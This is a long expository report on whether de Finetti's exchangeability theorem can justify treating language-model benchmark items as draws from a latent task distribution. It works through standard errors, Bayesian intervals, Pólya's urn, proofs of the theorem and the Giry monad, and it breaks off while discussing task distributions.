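# Can de Finetti's theorem justify treating AI benchmark results as draws from a latent distribution over tasks?

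## Benchmark scores and the claim that items are random draws

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and someone concludes that it will handle about 80% of similar prompts. That conclusion is about prompts nobody has tried. Evaluators often justify it by treating the 100 tasks as random draws from a much larger population of tasks, most of them unwritten, although few benchmarks were built by random sampling. De Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory about observations whose order carries no information, seems to offer a justification anyway. The subject of this report is whether it does.

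An *item* is one task in a benchmark, consisting of a prompt and a rule for scoring the answer, such as "What is 17 × 23?" with the rule that only 391 is right. The rule gives each answer a *score*, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the benchmark's score is the average over items, such as 0.80. A *random variable* is a quantity whose value is uncertain but can be assigned probabilities. For example, the score on item 7 is a random variable before the run. Its *distribution* lists the possible values with their probabilities, say 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Two random variables are *independent* if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, as with two dice thrown in different rooms. They are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) if they also have the same distribution, as repeated throws of the same die do.

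Observations are *conditionally independent* given some quantity if they would be independent for anyone who knew that quantity. For someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, each toss is independent of the rest, but for someone who does not know the bias, a run of heads is evidence about it and so raises the probability of heads on the next toss.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, assume that a language model has an unknown success rate θ and, given θ, gets each benchmark item right with probability θ, independently of the others. In their simplest set-up, θ is at first equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first answer has an even chance of being right. After 80 right answers in 100, the probability of getting the next item right is 81/102, or 79%, which is close to the conclusion in the opening example. But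 the calculation assumes, without testing it, that the same θ applies to the next item as to the first hundred.

### Miller's super-population

Bowyer and colleagues remark that it is common to assume that a benchmark's questions are i.i.d. Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic states the idea behind this assumption outright for language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), he asks the reader to suppose that the questions "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions".

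With the supposition in place there is something definite to estimate. Write s_i for the score on item i. Miller splits it into x_i, the average score the model would get if someone asked it item i over and over, and ε_i, the luck of the particular answer. The target is μ, the mean score over the whole super-population, and the observed average s̄ over n items is the estimate of it. The central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws form a bell curve around the true mean, then gives the typical size of the error. For items scored right or wrong, this *standard error* is

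SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error (SE) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Miller's 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE, which here runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

Miller decomposes the squared error behind those 4 points as (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n. Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and E[σ_i²] is the average noise in answering a given item. In his worked example, where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so asking every item repeatedly can remove at most two thirds of the squared error. The remaining third shrinks only with more items, and it exists only on the supposition that the items are random draws. If the benchmark is not a sample of anything, chance played no part in the choice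 of items, and there is no such error to estimate.

Bowyer and colleagues criticize the formula for a different reason. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contain the true θ only 92.5% of the time, and a model that answers every item correctly gets an interval of zero width, as though its success rate were certain. They recommend other intervals, including Wilson's, which runs from about 71% to 87% for a score of 80 out of 100. The correction is worth making on small benchmarks, but in this setting it still assumes that questions are i.i.d.

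That assumption has since become common. *L2-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks in second-language education, follows Miller's recommendations and treats its tasks as a sample from "a hypothetical super-population of language-education tasks". Chandrahas (2026) implements the statistics in a Python library, *evalci*, and describes an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of "an underlying population quantity". The choice affects rankings. When Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, plots one standard error on either side of what it calls the "true" mean score. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, most scorers report a standard error next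 to the accuracy by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, so an evaluator can publish an error bar without saying which population the items came from.

Most benchmark papers have published no error bars. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their review ends in 2024, the year of Miller's paper, so it does not cover any later change in practice. Other evaluators hold the items fixed and report only the variation between repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites MLE-bench and PaperBench as examples.

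### Three scores behind one number

Those two kinds of error bar measure uncertainty about different quantities. The *fixed-benchmark score* is the model's expected score on the items in the benchmark, the average it would approach if someone reran the same 100 items many times. The *population score* is its expected score on the hypothetical population that evaluators say the items come from (Miller's μ). The *deployment score* is its expected score on the prompts it receives in actual use.

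An invented example shows how much a model's accuracy can differ between a benchmark, the population of exam questions and actual use. Suppose a medical benchmark contains two kinds of question: factual recall, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and patient cases, which it gets right 50% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of the population of exam questions is recall, that the benchmark happens to contain slightly more recall than that, and that doctors who use the model mostly ask about cases.

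| | Recall questions | Patient cases | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 benchmark items | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| Population of exam questions | 70% | 30% | 78% |
| Questions in the clinic | 20% | 80% | 58% |

The model is the same in every row and only the mix of questions changes. Miller's interval for 80 out of 100 contains the population score of 78%, but the clinic's deployment score of 58% is 14 points below its lower end. More exam questions from the same population would not help, because with 10,000 of them the interval would shrink to less than a point on either side of roughly 78% and still exclude the clinic's score.

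NIST, the American standards agency, draws the first part of this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", the score on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The two measures therefore need separate intervals.

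The right score to estimate depends on the claim. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses the fixed-benchmark score for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems, and the population score when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) estimates accuracy on a finite bank of questions, so it does not need the i.i.d. assumption. That choice is coherent, but the resulting estimate does not support claims about similar prompts outside the bank.

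People who read benchmark scores usually want to know how well a model will perform in deployment. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) says benchmarks are meant to measure performance in a way that generalizes from their specific questions to real-world tasks, and argues that current ones do this poorly. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, imagines a model that scores 95% on questions from medical textbooks and then faces the noisier, more ambiguous questions of a clinic. It points out that tighter intervals reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution but do not help with the inference from benchmark to clinic. Government evaluators address that inference through test design. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises that test conditions should reflect the conditions of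 use as far as is practical. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which studies models that write code, defines the expected score as a function of the prompt distribution, with separate symbols for the source and target prompts.

### Grounds for calling items draws

The claim that items are random draws is sometimes true. If an evaluator has a file of 5,000 exam questions and uses a random-number generator to pick 100 of them, the score on the 100 is evidence about the 5,000 whatever anyone believes about the questions. Random sampling is the strongest ground for the claim, but it is uncommon. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling from a defined task space for at least some items, and 7.0% used nothing else. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever datasets are readily accessible, was the only method in 12.3% and part of the method in another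 27.0%. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of cases. These percentages rest on reviewers' readings of the papers, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed moderately, but no plausible amount of miscoding would make random sampling the norm.

Even a truly random sample of items supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with on paper, so a random sample of them would still be a poor guide to how well a model handles large, awkward numbers.

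An evaluator can assume that benchmark items behave like random draws even if no one drew them. Miller does this openly, describing a hypothetical population in a sentence that begins with "Suppose". Such a modelling assumption is a claim about the world and can be false. Berk and Freedman's *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), written about social science, calls inference from convenience samples "a risky business" and holds that no statistical technique gets far without a deep understanding of how the data came about. For a benchmark, that means knowing who wrote the items and which ones they kept or discarded.

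But such knowledge is of little use when the population is unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, comes closest to stating a testable consequence, which is that the original conclusions should generally hold on a new benchmark whose questions have the same difficulty distribution as the old one. That may be true, but someone who writes a second benchmark has no independent way to tell whether its questions come from the same "question universe" as the first. If the scores disagree, one can always reply that the questions came from a different universe.

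A third way to defend the claim starts from what the evaluator knows and assumes nothing about where the items came from. Before the model has answered anything, the evaluator sees no reason to treat one position in the list differently from another. With three items, "right, right, wrong" then gets the same probability as "wrong, right, right". If reordering never changes the probability of any pattern of answers, the answers are *exchangeable* for that evaluator. Exchangeability is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, because i.i.d. observations are always exchangeable but exchangeable ones need not be independent. Tosses of the bent coin are exchangeable for someone who doesn't know its bias, even though each toss gives that person information about the next. Exchangeability also doesn't require a lottery or a population of unwritten tasks.

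De Finetti's theorem addresses this last ground. It shows that the observations in an infinite exchangeable sequence behave as independent draws from an unknown distribution, which is the structure that Bowyer and colleagues and Miller assume. An evaluator who could rely on the theorem would need only the modest judgement that the items' order doesn't matter, instead of a doubtful claim about where they came from. The remaining questions are whether a finite, hand-built benchmark meets the theorem's conditions, whether the unknown distribution is a distribution over tasks, and whether any part of the result extends to a prompt outside the benchmark.

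## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Random variables X₁, …, X_n are *exchangeable* if the list has the same joint distribution in whatever order one writes it. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, puts the condition as an equation. For every reordering π of the positions 1 to n, and all sets A₁, …, A_n of possible values,

P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, X_n ∈ A_n) = P(X_π(1) ∈ A₁, …, X_π(n) ∈ A_n)

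An endless sequence is *infinitely exchangeable* if its first n members are exchangeable for every n.

For answers scored 1 or 0, exchangeability means that the probability of a pattern of answers depends only on how many 1s it contains. An evaluator with exchangeable probabilities for 100 items therefore has to settle only 101 numbers, the probabilities of getting each total from 0 to 100 right. The probability of getting 80 right, for example, is divided equally among all patterns with 80 right answers. Exchangeability also implies that every item has the same probability of success before the run. An evaluator who knows that the items go from easy to hard will not accept this, because she thinks failure is more likely near the end of the list.

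### Pólya's urn

An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how observations can be exchangeable without being independent. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end. The probability of red, red, black is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

and the probability of black, red, red is

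1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

The two products agree because the urn holds two, three and then four balls whichever colours come up, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. In general, a sequence of n draws with s reds has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)! whatever their order, so the draws are exchangeable.

The draws are far from independent. The probability of red on the second draw is 2/3 after a red ball and 1/3 after a black one, and on the third draw it is 3/4 after two reds. But for someone who has seen no earlier draws, the probability of red is 1/2 on the five-hundredth draw, as it is on the first.

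### The theorem for right and wrong answers

De Finetti's theorem in its original form concerns sequences of 0s and 1s. If such a sequence is infinitely exchangeable, there is a probability distribution F on the numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every n and every pattern x₁, …, x_n with s ones,

P(x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dF(θ)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The expression θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) is the probability of the pattern for independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this over the possible values of θ, with weights from F. Suppose F puts half its weight on 0.6 and half on 0.9. The probability of right, right, wrong is then ½ × 0.6² × 0.4 + ½ × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 0.11.

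*A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) notes that the converse also holds and that only one F fits a given sequence. Probabilists call F the *mixing measure*. The *directing measure* is the unknown distribution from which the observations behave as independent draws. For 0s and 1s, it is a coin with bias θ.

For Pólya's urn, F is the uniform distribution, so all values of θ are equally likely. The formula then gives red, red, black the probability ∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the same as before. We can therefore produce these draws either with the urn, where every draw alters the odds, or by picking θ at random once and repeatedly tossing a coin with that fixed bias. No amount of data could distinguish the two methods, since they give every sequence of colours the same probability.

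### From counts in a long urn to the formula

One proof begins by looking far ahead. Take the first N answers, with N much larger than n, and suppose that M of them are right. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the M right answers among the N places equally probable. The first n answers therefore behave like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn with N balls, of which M are red. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

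P(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_M P(M of the first N are right) × C(N − n, M − s) / C(N, M)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b places out of a. The fraction is the share of all arrangements that begin with the pattern in question. This equation is exact.

As N grows with n fixed, removing n balls changes the urn's composition less and less. With 6 red balls out of 10, the probability of drawing red, red, black without replacement is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or 0.167. With 600 out of 1,000 it is 0.1442, and with replacement it is 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144. In the limit, the fraction becomes θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), where θ replaces M/N.

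It remains to show that the evaluator's probabilities for the share M/N converge as N grows. Kirsch does this with *moments*, the expected values of the powers of the share. The k-th power of M/N is an average over all N^k ways of picking k positions, repetitions allowed, where each pick contributes 1 if the answers at those positions are all right and 0 otherwise. At most (k − 1)^k × N^(k−1) picks repeat a position, a fraction of the total that vanishes as N grows. By exchangeability, all the other picks have the same expected value, the probability that the first k answers are all right. The k-th moment therefore converges to that probability, and because moments determine a distribution on a bounded interval, the distribution of M/N converges to some F. Combining the two limits turns the sum into the integral.

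The argument also shows that an evaluator's probabilities of one right answer, two in a row, three in a row and so on determine F completely, because they are its moments. In Pólya's urn these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which are the moments of the uniform distribution.

*De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) credits the proof using counts to Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932. De Finetti had used Fourier methods. Taking the limit requires an infinite sequence, so a benchmark of 100 items gives only the exact equation for N = 100.

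In an infinitely exchangeable sequence, the share of right answers converges with probability one to a limit, θ, and F describes the evaluator's uncertainty about θ before the run. Someone who applies the theorem to a benchmark is therefore imagining that the list of items goes on forever. This version of the formula includes scores but not prompts, so θ by itself is a single long-run percentage and contains no information about which kinds of task are common.

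### Predicting the next items

To predict item 101 after 80 right answers in 100, the evaluator divides the probability of the whole pattern including a further success by the probability of the pattern she has seen:

P(next right) = ∫ θ^81 (1 − θ)^20 dF(θ) / ∫ θ^80 (1 − θ)^20 dF(θ)

With a uniform F, this is 81/102, or about 0.794, an instance of the *rule of succession*, (s + 1)/(n + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the uniform distribution behind the rule to Laplace's work of 1774. Pólya's urn gives the same answer without integrals, because after 80 red and 20 black draws it contains 81 red balls and 21 black.

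A forecast for the next 100 items needs a spread as well as a centre. Two things are uncertain: the value of θ, and the luck of the next 100 answers given θ. The variance of the future score is the sum of the two parts,

Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/100 = 0.00159 + 0.00162 = 0.00321

where both expectations use F as revised by the first 100 answers. The square root is 0.057, so the score on the next 100 items has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points around 79.4%. That is noticeably more than the 4-point standard error in Miller's formula, which measures uncertainty about a long-run average and leaves out the luck of a second test. A second test of 10,000 items would have very little luck left in it, but its score would still have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, because 100 answers leave that much doubt about θ.

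The uniform F in these calculations is a choice. Exchangeability guarantees that some F exists and does not favour any particular one. An urn that starts with a red and b black balls corresponds to the *beta distribution* with parameters a and b, as *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows, and it predicts the next success with probability (s + a)/(n + a + b). The starting balls act like answers the evaluator has already seen. Different starting urns give these probabilities for the next item:

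| Evaluator's F | Before testing | After 80 right of 100 | After 8,000 right of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black (uniform) | 50.0% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 10 red, 10 black | 50.0% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| 100 red, 20 black | 83.3% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| 20 red, 100 black | 16.7% | 45.5% | 79.2% |
| All weight on θ = 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The evaluators in the first four rows start with very different estimates and end within a point of one another. On a 100-item benchmark, though, the evaluator's prior opinion of the model can still matter a lot.

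In the last row, the evaluator learns nothing from the results. If F puts all its weight on one value, the integral reduces to a single product and the answers are independent, with a probability she regards as known. She would then treat 8,000 successes in 10,000 as an extraordinary coincidence and leave her forecast unchanged, even though her probabilities are exchangeable.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. An evaluator who gives equal prior weight to θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.9, and none to any other value, will be 99% sure that θ = 0.9 after seeing 80 right answers in 100. She will then put the chance that the next answer is right at about 90%. More data with the same 80% frequency would make her even more certain of 0.9, although it doesn't match that frequency.

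This is consistent with a theorem of de Finetti's which Cifarelli and Regazzini report: for exchangeable events, the probability of the next success comes close to the observed frequency, with a probability as near to one as desired, once the sample is large enough. That last probability is the evaluator's own. Someone certain that θ is 0.6 or 0.9 is also certain that the frequency will not settle at 0.8, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case where it does. An F that puts some weight on every part of the interval avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use one.

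Perfect scores make the choice of F more important. Suppose a model gets all 100 items right. With a uniform F, the probability that it gets the next item right is 101/102, about 99%, but the probability that it gets the next 100 all right is only 101/201, about one half. The probability that it never fails is zero, and would remain zero after any number of successes. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different F, which puts half the weight on θ = 1 and spreads the other half uniformly. Wagenmakers and colleagues work out its consequences. With this F, after the same 100 successes, the probability that the next 100 are all right is 99.5%. Two evaluators who treat the answers as exchangeable and see the same perfect run can therefore disagree this much about a system's reliability solely because they chose different F.

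### Intervals for small benchmarks

The same formula underlies the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks. They start with a uniform F, update it using the answers, and report the middle 95% of the resulting distribution, which after S right answers in N is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For 80 out of 100, the interval is almost the same as Wilson's. It differs more from Miller's for scores near 0 or 100%. On a 15-problem round of the 2025 AIME competition, some of their intervals based on the central limit theorem extended below 0 or above 100%. For a model with 15 right out of 15, Miller's interval has zero width, while the uniform F gives an interval from about 79% to 99.8%.

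To compare the methods, they simulated benchmarks whose true θ they knew. They drew 100 values of θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each value generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 simulated benchmarks. On each one they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often these contained the true θ. They repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers.

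Intervals based on the central limit theorem had less than their nominal coverage at every size. At 100 items, the 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, and the shortfall was larger with fewer items. Bootstrapping, which resampled the observed answers 10,000 times, did not fix the shortfall. Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals, an older method with guaranteed coverage, were wider than necessary.

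The Bayesian intervals were bound to perform well in this experiment because they assume the same uniform F that the simulation uses. The simulation follows de Finetti's formula, drawing θ from F and then answers given θ. When the two F's match, a 95% interval must contain θ 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, in which they drew θ from the beta distributions that correspond to the 10-and-10, 100-and-20 and 20-and-100 urns but still computed intervals with a uniform F. The intervals then tended to be too wide, though this error shrank quickly as items were added, and their coverage generally did not fall below that of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Fixing θ at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, with 3,000 simulated benchmarks for each value, gave similar results. A uniform F is therefore a fairly safe default for small benchmarks, at least for a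 single θ and a score that isn't perfect.

The questions in all these runs were exchangeable by design. In a further experiment, the questions came in groups, like several questions about one passage of text, and the simulated model did better on some groups than others. Results on two questions about the same passage are more alike than results on two questions about different passages, so an evaluator who can see the groups cannot treat all orderings of the results as equally likely. The simple Bayesian interval no longer had the right coverage. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian one that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

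### What de Finetti wanted from the theorem

Bruno de Finetti published the binary version of the theorem in 1931. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, Jules Haag had already defined exchangeable events and given an incomplete proof in a 1924 congress talk. De Finetti called such events "equivalent"; the name "exchangeable" came later, from either Pólya or Maurice Fréchet. De Finetti's 1937 essay *La prévision* combined the mathematics with the philosophy that had motivated it.

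De Finetti wanted to do without objective chances. A repeatable experiment is usually described as a series of independent trials, each with the same unknown probability of success. For him, a probability always belonged to some person and was roughly the price at which she would trade a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. He required only that her prices be coherent, meaning that no finite set of bets at those prices could guarantee her a loss. On this view an "unknown probability" makes little sense, since people do not have to discover their own betting prices by experiment. "Independent" is also a problem, because if the trials were independent for her, she could learn nothing about later trials from earlier ones, as in the last row of the table.

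But people do learn from frequencies, and de Finetti had to explain what justifies this. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe his answer in two stages. First, coherence alone requires that if someone gives each of the next n events the same probability, that probability equals the share of them she expects to occur. This links her probabilities to future frequencies. Second, linking them to past frequencies requires a further condition on her probabilities, and exchangeability is enough. It means that her probability for a sequence of outcomes depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, not on their order. The theorem then allows her to calculate as if there were an unknown chance θ with distribution F. She need not believe that either exists, because both are shorthand for her probabilities about things she can observe.

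Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that the formula leaves the status of θ open. A physicist who takes it to be a real propensity and a subjectivist who takes it to be a convenience will do the same calculations. The theorem shows that someone who judges a sequence exchangeable, and whose F isn't too narrow, is committed to letting past frequencies guide her forecasts. It does not show that the judgement is correct for a particular model and set of prompts, and de Finetti did not think mathematics could show this. For evaluators at least, it is therefore too generous to call the theorem a solution to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past, as Wagenmakers and colleagues do when listing what a subjectivist gains from it.

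De Finetti's evaluator therefore doesn't need Miller's super-population, but her conclusion is personal. Her probability of 79.4% for the next item follows from her F and the data, and the theorem can't be used to show that another evaluator who says 75% is wrong.

### Scores with more than two values

The theorem also covers benchmarks that give partial credit, as many do. If an answer can earn 0, ½ or 1, three long-run shares that add up to one replace the single number θ, and F describes uncertainty about all three together. De Finetti extended the result to sequences of real numbers in the 1930s, and in 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved it for observations in any compact Hausdorff space, a broad class that includes finite sets and closed intervals. An infinitely exchangeable sequence of such observations behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the evaluator's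 uncertainty about that distribution is a probability distribution over the candidates. Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed with a counterexample in 1979 that the result can fail without some restriction on the space.

This version matters for benchmarks because an observation can be a task paired with the model's score on it, not only a score. The unknown distribution is then a joint distribution over tasks and scores.

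## Distributions over distributions and the Giry monad

An evaluator who treats task-score pairs as draws from an unknown joint distribution has to consider several candidate distributions. She might assign probability 1/2 to one in which recall questions are common and 1/2 to one in which patient cases are common. Her uncertainty is then a probability distribution over distributions, not over tasks or scores. "Latent distribution" can refer to either the unknown joint distribution or the distribution over candidates, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

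If X is the set of possible observations, *PX* is the set of all probability distributions on X, and *PPX* is the set of all probability distributions on *PX*. When X contains only the scores 0 and 1, a distribution on X is determined by the probability of 1, so *PX* is the interval from 0 to 1. The F in the binary formula is a distribution on that interval, so it belongs to *PPX*. In general, directing measures belong to *PX* and mixing measures belong to *PPX*.

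An element of PPX assigns probabilities to sets of distributions, so we have to specify which sets count as events. The usual choice is the smallest collection that contains every set of the form "all distributions that give S a probability below t", for any event S in X and number t, and is closed under complements and countable unions. The evaluator can then assign a probability to a statement such as "the success rate is below 0.8".

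### The two operations of the Giry monad

The *Giry monad* consists of the step from X to PX and two operations that connect the levels. Michèle Giry described it around 1980, following work by William Lawvere in 1962, according to the *Giry monad* entry in nLab, an online reference on category theory.

One operation sends a point x to δ_x, the distribution that puts all its probability on x. The point can itself be a distribution. If an evaluator is sure that a coin is fair, her opinion is the element of PPX that puts all its probability on the fair-coin distribution.

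The other operation averages a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. For μ in PPX, the average gives an event S the probability

avg(μ)(S) = ∫ q(S) μ(dq)

where q runs over PX. (This μ is a mixing measure and has nothing to do with Miller's μ, the mean score of a population.) If half the weight is on a success rate of 0.6 and half on 0.9, the average is a success rate of 0.75, which is the evaluator's probability that the next answer is right.

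The word "monad" means that the two operations obey certain rules. Turning a distribution q into certainty about q and then averaging gives q back, and so does replacing each outcome of q with certainty about that outcome and then averaging. When distributions are nested three levels deep, the order of averaging makes no difference. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to the opinions of two colleagues, one of whom is split evenly between success rates of 0.6 and 0.9 while the other is sure of 0.5. She can merge their opinions into one distribution, with weights of ¼ on 0.6, ¼ on 0.9 and ½ on 0.5, and average that to get 0.625. Or she can average each colleague's opinion first, getting 0.75 and 0.5, and then average those, which also gives 0.625.

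A *probabilistic map*, or Markov kernel, from X to Y is a function that assigns to each x a distribution on Y. To chain a map k from X to Y with a map h from Y to Z, start at x and let k give a distribution on Y. Applying h to every y yields a distribution on Z for each of them, and hence a distribution over distributions on Z. Averaging turns this into one distribution on Z:

(h ∘ k)(C | x) = ∫ h(C | y) k(dy | x)

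For finite sets this is matrix multiplication.

### Information lost by averaging

Two evaluators disagree about a device that produces successes and failures. The first is sure it works like a fair coin. The second thinks it either always succeeds or always fails, with probability ½ for each. Both opinions average to a success rate of ½, so the evaluators agree about the next trial. But the first evaluator gives two successes in a row a probability of ¼, and the second gives them ½. For ten in a row, the probabilities are 1/1,024 and ½.

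Moss and Perrone (2022), in *Probability monads with submonads of deterministic states*, call the averaging operation "far from injective", meaning that many different elements of PPX have the same average. They compare a computer program that chooses between true and false every time it runs with one that chooses once and returns that value forever. It takes at least two runs to tell the programs apart.

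Two draws are not always enough to tell two distributions over success rates apart. The uniform distribution and the distribution with equal weights on 0.211 and 0.789 (more exactly, ½ ± 1/√12) both give one, two and three successes in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They first differ at four in a row, which has probability 0.200 under the uniform distribution and 0.194 under the other. Moss and Perrone prove that, for any space of observations, the probabilities for repeated draws of every length together determine the element of PPX. These probabilities describe the whole procedure of choosing a q and then drawing from it, so someone who could observe only one long run from one q would not know them.

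### The theorem for general observations

The general form of de Finetti's theorem connects exchangeable sequences with PPX. Write X^ℕ for the set of endless sequences of observations, and q^ℕ for the distribution of a sequence of independent draws from q. Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021), in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, state the theorem for *standard Borel spaces*, which include all finite and countable sets, the real numbers, and pairs or sequences of such things. A probability distribution p on X^ℕ is exchangeable if and only if there is a μ in PPX with

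p = ∫ q^ℕ μ(dq)

Written out for events S₁, …, S_n in the first n places, the equation is

p(S₁ × … × S_n) = ∫ q(S₁) × … × q(S_n) μ(dq)

and only one μ satisfies it for a given p. The distribution p is what one gets by drawing q from μ once and then drawing every observation from that q. If μ is certain of a single q, the observations are i.i.d. At the other extreme, if μ gives weight only to distributions that are certain of one outcome, every sequence is constant and the first observation reveals all the rest. The device that always succeeds or always fails is of this kind.

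Some restriction like the one to standard Borel spaces is necessary. Dubins and Freedman (1979), in *Exchangeable Processes Need Not Be Mixtures of Independent, Identically Distributed Random Variables*, start from a process that obeys the theorem. The process first draws a bias b uniformly between 0 and 1. Each observation is then a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits come from a new, endless series of tosses of a coin with bias b. Each number determines b, because b is the share of 1s among its digits.

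Dubins and Freedman then remove most of the numbers, leaving a set S that they build by choosing points one at a time in a transfinite construction. The set of sequences made from points in S intersects every event of positive probability, so the process can be restricted to S without changing any probabilities. But for each b, S contains only countably many numbers whose digits have 1s in the proportion b. The restricted process is still exchangeable. If it were a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, the uniqueness of μ would force the components to be the original coin-tossing distributions. Each of these would have to put all its probability on a countable part of S, but it gives that part probability zero, so the distributions that the theorem requires do not exist on S.

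The standard Borel condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dubins and Freedman describe a non-standard space where the theorem holds. *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem* (2020) proves it on any Hausdorff space if the common distribution of the observations is *Radon*, a regularity property that rules out counterexamples like Dubins and Freedman's. *De Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions* (2023) characterizes the exchangeable processes that are conditionally i.i.d.

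These measure-theoretic conditions should not worry an evaluator. Prompts are finite strings from a finite alphabet, so there are only countably many of them, and scores are numbers. Pairs of prompts and scores therefore form a standard Borel space. If the theorem fails to apply to a benchmark, it will be because the sequence of pairs is not infinitely exchangeable.

### From tasks and responses to a success rate

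Let T be the set of tasks. A *task distribution* Q is an element of PT and determines how often each kind of task comes up. The *response rule* f gives, for each task t, the probability f(t) that the model succeeds on it, so it is a probabilistic map from T to {0, 1}. Chaining Q with f gives the *success rate*

θ = ∫ f(t) Q(dt)

In the medical example, Q is 70% recall questions and 30% patient cases, f is 0.9 on recall and 0.5 on cases, and θ is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

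The chaining includes an averaging step. Applying f to every task produces a spread of success probabilities, here 0.9 with weight 70% and 0.5 with weight 30%. This spread is a distribution over distributions on {0, 1}. Averaging reduces it to a single success probability, 0.78, and an evaluator who records only scores sees the result after averaging.

Suppose one model has a ½ chance of solving each task, while another is certain to solve half the tasks in the population and certain to fail the other half. If each item is a fresh draw from Q and each model gets one attempt at it, every pattern of n scores has probability (½)^n for both models, so no number of items would distinguish them. In the example of the fair coin and the device that always succeeds or always fails, two trials were enough because the same coin or device produced both. Here, every item brings a new task, so the averaging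 happens again at each one. Asking each item twice would separate the models, since the first would get a quarter of the items right both times and the second would get half right both times.

The theorem for scores alone therefore yields a distribution F over θ, but θ does not determine Q. Even if we knew f, we could not in general recover Q from θ. Suppose there is a third kind of question on which the medical model succeeds 70% of the time. A success rate of 78% then fits both a mix of 70% recall questions and 30% patient cases and a mix of 40% recall questions and 60% questions of the third kind.

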